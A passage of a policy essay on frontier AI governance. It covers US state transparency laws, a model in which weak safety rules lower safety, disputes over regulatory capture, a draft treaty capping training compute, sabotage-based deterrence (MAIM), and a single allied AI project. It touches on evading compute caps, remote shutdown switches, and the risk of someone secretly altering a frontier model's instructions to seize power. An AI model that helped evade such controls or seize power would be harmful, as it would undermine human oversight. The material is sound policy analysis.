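A developer can also keep its best model to itself. California requires a public report only when a model is released, so a company that uses a model just for its own research doesn't have to publish one. A large company must still send the state a summary of internal risks, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *new law establishes ai safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois. But California keeps these summaries out of public records, so competitors and customers may not know how far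 ahead the leader is. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for months in 2026, though this doesn't show that a developer would withhold a model to avoid a report.

Amodei's principles would make withholding a model less useful, because the risk assessments, tests and wait would apply to internal use. A rule that applied only to releases could widen the leader's lead, as voluntary withholding can.

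Moving out of California would not exempt a developer from the state's law if it still wanted customers there. According to Crowell & Moring, the three state laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in the state, wherever the company is. To avoid all three, a developer would have to give up its customers in California, New York and Illinois, and few that need revenue to pay for chips could afford to. A foreign laboratory that publishes its weights for free has less to lose, and a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no property in the United States. If such laboratories ignored the rules while American developers obeyed them, the American leaders could lose part of their advantage.

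### When a weak safety rule makes AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies how a rule can lower the safety of AI products. Its model has two kinds of company. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, such as a healthcare provider, adapts it to one field and takes the product to market. Both can invest in the product's performance and safety.

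The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one company or both. The generalist then invests, the specialist adds to what the generalist has built, and the two share the revenue. If either withdraws, both earn nothing.

In the simplest example, revenue equals performance plus safety, each company gets half, and adding an amount x to either quality costs x². A company that adds x units of safety therefore gains x/2 − x², which is highest when x is 0.25. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5.

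Now suppose a rule requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.4, which is below its current level. The generalist can then add no safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The generalist's income from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so it gains overall. The specialist complies because it still earns money from performance, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

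The generalist earns 0.1875 from safety if it invests as before and half the required level if it invests nothing. It therefore stops investing once the required level exceeds 0.375. A requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A requirement somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer, even though the generalist still invests nothing. If the requirement is too strict, the companies withdraw.

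The table follows from the same example. Profits include what each company earns from performance.

| Required level of safety | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| Generalist must reach 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.373 | 0.400 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

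In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. A promise alone could not produce this result, because once the generalist has invested 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. The generalist foresees this and invests less. The rule solves this commitment problem by holding the specialist to its share.

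Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs have this quadratic form and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule, there is always some weak rule on the specialist that lowers safety. Safety also fell in simulations where the companies negotiated how to share the revenue after learning the rule. Rules on both companies can also backfire if they are badly set. A rule on the generalist alone does not, because no other company invests before the generalist, so there is no earlier contribution that could shrink.

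The state laws and Amodei's principles bind the developers of general-purpose AI models, so they avoid the placement that does the most harm in this model. But the model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and that companies respond only to revenue, cost and the rule. A developer that stopped investing in safety might also lose customers or face lawsuits.

The result concerns safety rather than concentration. The model has only one generalist, so it can't show whether a rule would help one frontier developer against another. But in the example, a weak rule on the specialist moves profit to the generalist. If the specialists were small companies and the generalist were one of a few frontier developers, the rule would favour the larger company and make the product less safe.

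### The dispute over capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, expects Amodei's plan to lead to this. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that the established companies, which have large legal teams, would write the rules aimed at them and "close the club behind them". He also complains that Amodei explains at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off.

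His first complaint seems to conflict with the proposal's scope, because a law that covers only frontier developers would not apply to a small video company. The law could still shut out a company that wanted to become a frontier developer, especially if later amendments lowered the threshold.

The complaint about officials is more serious. Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day, and the regulator lets one use its model in research after 60 days and the other after 150. The first gets a three-month head start, which is about as long as leads at the frontier usually last. A regulator could therefore choose the leader without blocking either model. In his earlier essay, Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions but did not describe them. California's officials have much less of this influence because they collect reports and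 can't delay a release.

Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, agrees with much of the November essay but wants to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. According to Common Dreams, he says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws. He suggests writing a federal bill based on the essay and publicly asking Anthropic whether it supports the bill.

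Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do later. They think companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

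Mowshowitz has a similar worry about risk reports, because he can't see how to specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and he regards the framework as written for the law and the safety policy as the real one. If he is right, experienced companies could easily satisfy the law without becoming safer, while a newcomer would still have to learn how to produce the documents.

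The critics disagree about what captured rules would do. Le Pogam expects them to keep competitors out, which would increase concentration, while Bullock expects them to barely restrain the leaders, which would leave concentration about where it would have been without the law.

The way the state laws were drafted fits Bullock's worry slightly better than Le Pogam's. The New York negotiations removed requirements that the governor thought too broad, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services replaced the attorney general as the recipient of developers' safety reports. In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the House passed it, released a voluntary framework designed to fit the three states' requirements. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three laws.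 None of this shows that the leading companies obtained a clause that raised their smaller rivals' costs. Their support also doesn't prove that the laws are weak, since a company may accept a real burden to avoid different rules in every state.

Defenders of the state laws argue that they require little and apply to few companies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Most of the duties also fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which suggests that the laws were not meant to protect those companies from smaller ones.

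Leading AI developers don't seem able to write federal rules as they please. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The Trump administration had already condemned the industry's request for an antitrust exemption.

A law can also be influenced later, when officials fill in the details. Singer and colleagues list several decisions California still has to make, including which companies to cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. Since working on that advice, one author has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has moved to the California office that receives the developers' reports. Companies and regulators are hiring from the same small group of experts. The state needs people who understand the technology, and these moves don't show that anyone slanted the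 advice.

Drafts, lobbying letters and cost estimates could show which kind of capture is happening. If the leading developers asked a state to lower its revenue threshold from $500 million to $50 million, and the state agreed without adding to the leaders' duties, Le Pogam's charge would be hard to dismiss. If they instead asked for and got longer deadlines and fewer audits for themselves, Bullock would have the better case.

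## International compute caps, sabotage threats and a single joint project

A law in California or New York can hold back American developers but can't stop a foreign laboratory from overtaking them. States could respond by agreeing on a worldwide cap on training, by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, or by replacing competing projects with a single one. Any of these could give somebody a reason to move early, and all shift power to whoever runs the arrangement.

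### A treaty that caps training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that building it too early could well cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards it, perhaps for decades. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next contender would probably take a couple of years to catch up if the two countries paused without binding anyone else.

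The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban starts at a hundredth of the training size at which California begins to require paperwork. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two well-known open-weight models, took roughly four and five times the permitted amount, respectively. People could keep using such models because the treaty doesn't restrict the use of existing AI.

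To enforce the ban, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what their owners do with them. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A government that broke the rules would face sanctions, and if those failed, coalition members could disrupt its project by other means.

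### Why a cap on computing power is not enough

AI also improves when researchers find better training methods, which can take little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation used to develop each. A quarter of them took almost no computation. About half would still have been possible under a cap of either eight H100s or the computation that trained GPT-2 in 2019. MIRI's draft is looser than either cap, since it would let anyone run 16 H100s and train a model with about five times GPT-2's computation without asking permission.

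The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and whatever companies keep secret. But researchers with limited computation would abandon bad ideas sooner. The computation behind these innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap could slow research more in 2028 than it would have in the past.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it legally. Other estimates of the yearly improvement are as high as 60-fold, which would shorten the wait to just over one year. The draft's backers think that only thousands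 or tens of thousands of people can do this kind of research, few enough for the coalition to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

### What a state would do before the cap

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to impose such a treaty. Chips could spread too widely to find, developers could learn to train one model across many small, unmonitored clusters, or they could build a model that is dangerous to use at all. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards, so a treaty that came too late would have to police far smaller groups of chips. Barnett counts models that can automate AI research among the dangerous ones, so part of the opportunity may already be gone if AI systems now help to build their successors, as Amodei wrote in September 2026.

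Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips so that they still have unmonitored capacity after it begins. They wouldn't need many, since a thousand hidden H100s running at half speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought 660 times as much computing power as those thousand chips into China by the end of 2025.

A state could also hurry to finish a powerful model before the deadline. Since the treaty lets people use existing models, the best one trained by then might remain the best legal model for decades. Negotiators could try to remove this incentive by outlawing any model finished after the talks began. But the weights of a top open model take up only about one terabyte, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted.

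Whether a state would rush depends on why it signs. A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone gains little by getting closer to it first. One that signs because the United States and China threaten sanctions may see the cap only as a loss, and it has the most reason to stockpile. The United States could also be tempted because, as Scher and colleagues admit, it would give up its technological lead under the treaty.

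They suggest phasing the treaty in, starting with transparency and confidence-building. As in the three-period example of a preventive bid, gradual steps make a desperate gamble less attractive, but they also give stockpilers more time. An international chip count before any cap is announced would reduce that problem, because a state can't easily hide chips that inspectors have already recorded.

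Preparing for a cap could itself concentrate the chip market. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from large data centres, where chips are easier to track. He also wants chip manufacturing to stay concentrated. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and this policy would send them more customers even if no treaty followed.

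### Two governments in charge

An executive council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can react quickly, and expect other powerful states to join later. Every other country would depend on these two governments for permission to train a medium-sized model. But the United States and China would have to stop their own most advanced work, unlike the five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

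Some designs would give the enforcer even more direct control. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest chips that count their own operations or work only with a licence, and large clusters with a remote shutdown switch. Such a switch would make the cap much harder to evade. Whoever held it could also turn off a competitor's or critic's data centre and claim to be acting for safety.

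Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This reply is strong if somebody can build a superintelligence and keep control of it. They doubt that anyone can do so with present methods. If they are right, the risk of extinction is the better argument for accepting a powerful enforcer.

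The treaty could also lead to the race it was meant to prevent. If a government suspected a rival of running a secret project, it might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence itself. Because the draft leaves chips and data centres in place, a state that broke away could make fast progress. If the coalition dismantled them instead, rebuilding could take a decade or more, but the world would lose most of the benefits of existing AI in the meantime.

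### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a limit that needs no treaty. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt, by means ranging from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because rivals have reason to fear such a project whether the state running it loses control of the AI or keeps control.

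In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear missile attack is hard to miss. MAIM requires a state to strike before its rival finishes building an AI system, so the state has to judge how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can do this reliably. Satellites can find data centres, but they may not detect a better training method. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for roughly this reason.

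Even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose a government watches 20 large foreign projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. Its analysts recognise a real bid 90 percent of the time, and mistake an ordinary project for one 10 percent of the time. On average they will raise 2.8 alarms, of which 0.9 will be correct. If every alarm led to an attack, about two attacks in three would hit an ordinary project.

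In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. A state hoarding chips ahead of a treaty would look much the same, so talk of a cap could provoke sabotage.

The threat gives both sides a reason to hurry. A leader can try to finish before anyone notices, hide its best work or spread it over several sites, much as Iraq did after the raid on Osirak. A follower may prefer to strike early, because the leader's AI could soon help defend its networks. AI Frontiers describes how this could escalate, with each side trying to attack first because it expects an attack. If AI could improve itself within days, neither side would have time to check whether an alarm was real.

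Sabotage also has to happen before training ends. A data centre that trains a frontier model at a single site is a large target, as the Osirak reactor was. But once training ends, the owner can copy the weights to other sites, and destroying the original data centre no longer removes the model. The attacker therefore has to act when it is least certain what the model will be able to do.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They want states to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, to open data centres to some scrutiny and to build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. According to AI Frontiers, they also want states to learn to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones, and suggest that AI could eventually help with verification. AI Frontiers doubts that such tools will exist in time, but still considers MAIM a useful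 starting point.

The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* suggest that states often hold back from preventive attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell recommended preventive nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both rivals became nuclear powers. If the leader in AI expects the same hesitation, the threat of sabotage won't stop it.

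If MAIM works, no state gets far ahead of the rest. But it mainly protects states that can carry out sabotage and survive the response. A country such as Brazil could have its project sabotaged without being able to deter anyone else's. The balance between the great powers might not last either, because a state with better AI will probably be better at both launching and stopping cyberattacks. It could then disable its rivals' projects while protecting its own, in which case sabotage would help it become dominant.

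### One project for the allies

Governments could merge projects that are racing each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, it would buy each later generation and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

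Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, but the law would not forbid anyone to train a frontier model. When newer chips arrived, the partnership would pass its old ones on to others. Companies outside it could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's.

The plan takes as its example the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid part of the cost and the United States got first access to the aircraft's most advanced capabilities. In the AI project too, the American government would probably make the main decisions after consulting the other members, who could leave if they objected. The F-35 programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

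*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* ranks the allied project against a purely private and a purely American one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. The purely American project ranks higher for security, and both alternatives rank higher for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but the reasoning behind some of them is plausible. A project with a large lead can take longer to test its models, and a president would struggle to plan a surprise attack if several governments had to know about it.

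The proposal's defence of going from about four frontier projects to one is that rising costs are shrinking the field anyway. If training runs eventually cost $100 billion, only a few companies or states could pay for them. Costs have risen since 2024, yet in late 2026 several American developers were still only months apart. So far, rising costs have kept newcomers out but haven't left a single dominant developer, and merging the leading projects would probably concentrate power more than the market is doing.

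A developer that expected the partnership to take all the best chips from 2029 would have good reason to buy as many as possible in 2028 or rush its strongest model to market. States outside the project would have more at stake. According to the proposal, a rival that couldn't win the race could accept American dominance, seek an agreement or threaten to use force. The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, though it might share test results and let foreign inspectors confirm that it had no secret data centres.

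### The Baruch Plan and an excluded ally

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons. Under the plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

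The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States was still armed. If the United States had then changed its mind, the Soviet Union could have done little about it, which is another form of the commitment problem. The plan stalled at the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Soviet programme had begun well before Baruch presented the plan, so although the plan failed, it did not clearly backfire.

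An allied AI project would exclude China, so it would offer China less than the Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union. The plan's history also suggests that such an offer would be better if each side gave up something at every stage, so that neither had to disarm completely while the other kept its full strength.

Allies have their own reasons to be wary of a joint project. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the wartime Manhattan Project, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the United States kept them out of the decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. In an AI partnership, an ally that handed over its best researchers and the output of its chip factories would have little left to bargain with if the United States later shut it out. The ally would be safer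 if it kept control of something the project needed every year, such as the machines that make the chips.

### Who controls the only project

A single project also concentrates power inside the country that runs it. Louis-Napoleon's coup depended on soldiers who obeyed him. If AI systems did much of the work of officers, analysts and officials, someone planning a coup would need fewer people to cooperate. Anyone who could secretly change the only frontier model's instructions might need few allies.

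Several projects would check one another, because one developer's AI could help expose or resist another's. But they would also give more people the chance to attempt a seizure of power. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone in any given project tries to seize power with its AI, and that an attempt succeeds half the time if no rival project exists. The risk from a single project is then 1 percent. With four projects, the chance of an attempt is about 8 percent, so the overall risk is lower only if competition cuts the success rate below one in eight. Strict supervision by courts and parliaments might reduce the 2 percent figure for a single project, though the supervisors would have no comparable AI of their own to check the project's claims.

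The allied structure helps somewhat, because foreign governments and companies would want to know what the project was doing. The proposal also calls for oversight by Congress and the courts. But these checks depend on the partners' ability to leave. Once the project had absorbed every other developer and bought all the best chips, a partner that left would have no other developer to work with and none of the best chips.

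### Making rivals less afraid

A leading state could instead keep its project and try to convince its rivals that it won't use AI to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explore how the United States might do this. They aim to make preventive war less likely, but don't claim that restraint is the best way to do so.

Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much. Suppose the leading state would lose 30 in a preventive war and, if it were aggressive, would gain 100 by crushing its rivals later. A peaceful government would spend 20 on a gesture that prevented the war, but an aggressive one would do so just as readily, because the gesture would also give it time to become dominant. The rivals therefore learn nothing from the gesture. A penalty imposed only if the leader attacked would be more convincing, but here it would have to exceed 100.

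AI makes such a penalty harder to design. If AI brought enormous economic growth, a sum that seems ruinous today could become trivial. Governments also change, so rivals might trust the current president and still fear the next one. Patell and Guest discuss the following steps, among others.

| Step | How it could reassure rivals | What it costs the leading state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
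| Regular talks about its aims for AI | Rivals learn more about its intentions | Very little | An aggressive state would say the same things |
| AI trained to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Attacks become harder to plan | Some military uses of its own AI | Users can often get round refusals, and rivals can't easily check them |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | One person can no longer decide alone | Speed and secrecy | Congress may approve, or repeal the law |
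| Less secrecy for weapons developed with AI | More officials can object to their use | Protection from spies | It may reveal that new weapons are coming |
| AI chips kept in a country it doesn't control | The host can seize or destroy them after an attack | Safe possession of its chips | A dominant state might take them back |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | It can't use them to strike first | The option of a first strike | Nobody yet knows how to build or verify them reliably |

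The government's promises would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A pledge by the Pentagon would do little to reassure them if they thought an American company could quickly supply the same weapon.

Partial reassurance can be enough, because rivals are uncertain about more than the leader's intentions. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give any state overwhelming power, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get that power first, and a 40 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined risk is 10 percent. If the rival would go to war over any risk above 8 percent, measures that cut the 40 percent figure to 20 would lower the combined risk to 5 percent and prevent war. Patell and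 Guest point out that the measures may also be temporary, if the rival expects to catch up.

Most of these steps would make a preventive bid less likely but would not reduce concentration, because the United States would keep as large a lead as before. Keeping chips abroad is an exception, since it would give the host country some control over part of American AI. Stronger powers for Congress would spread control within the United States and make it harder for a president to use the same AI against Americans.
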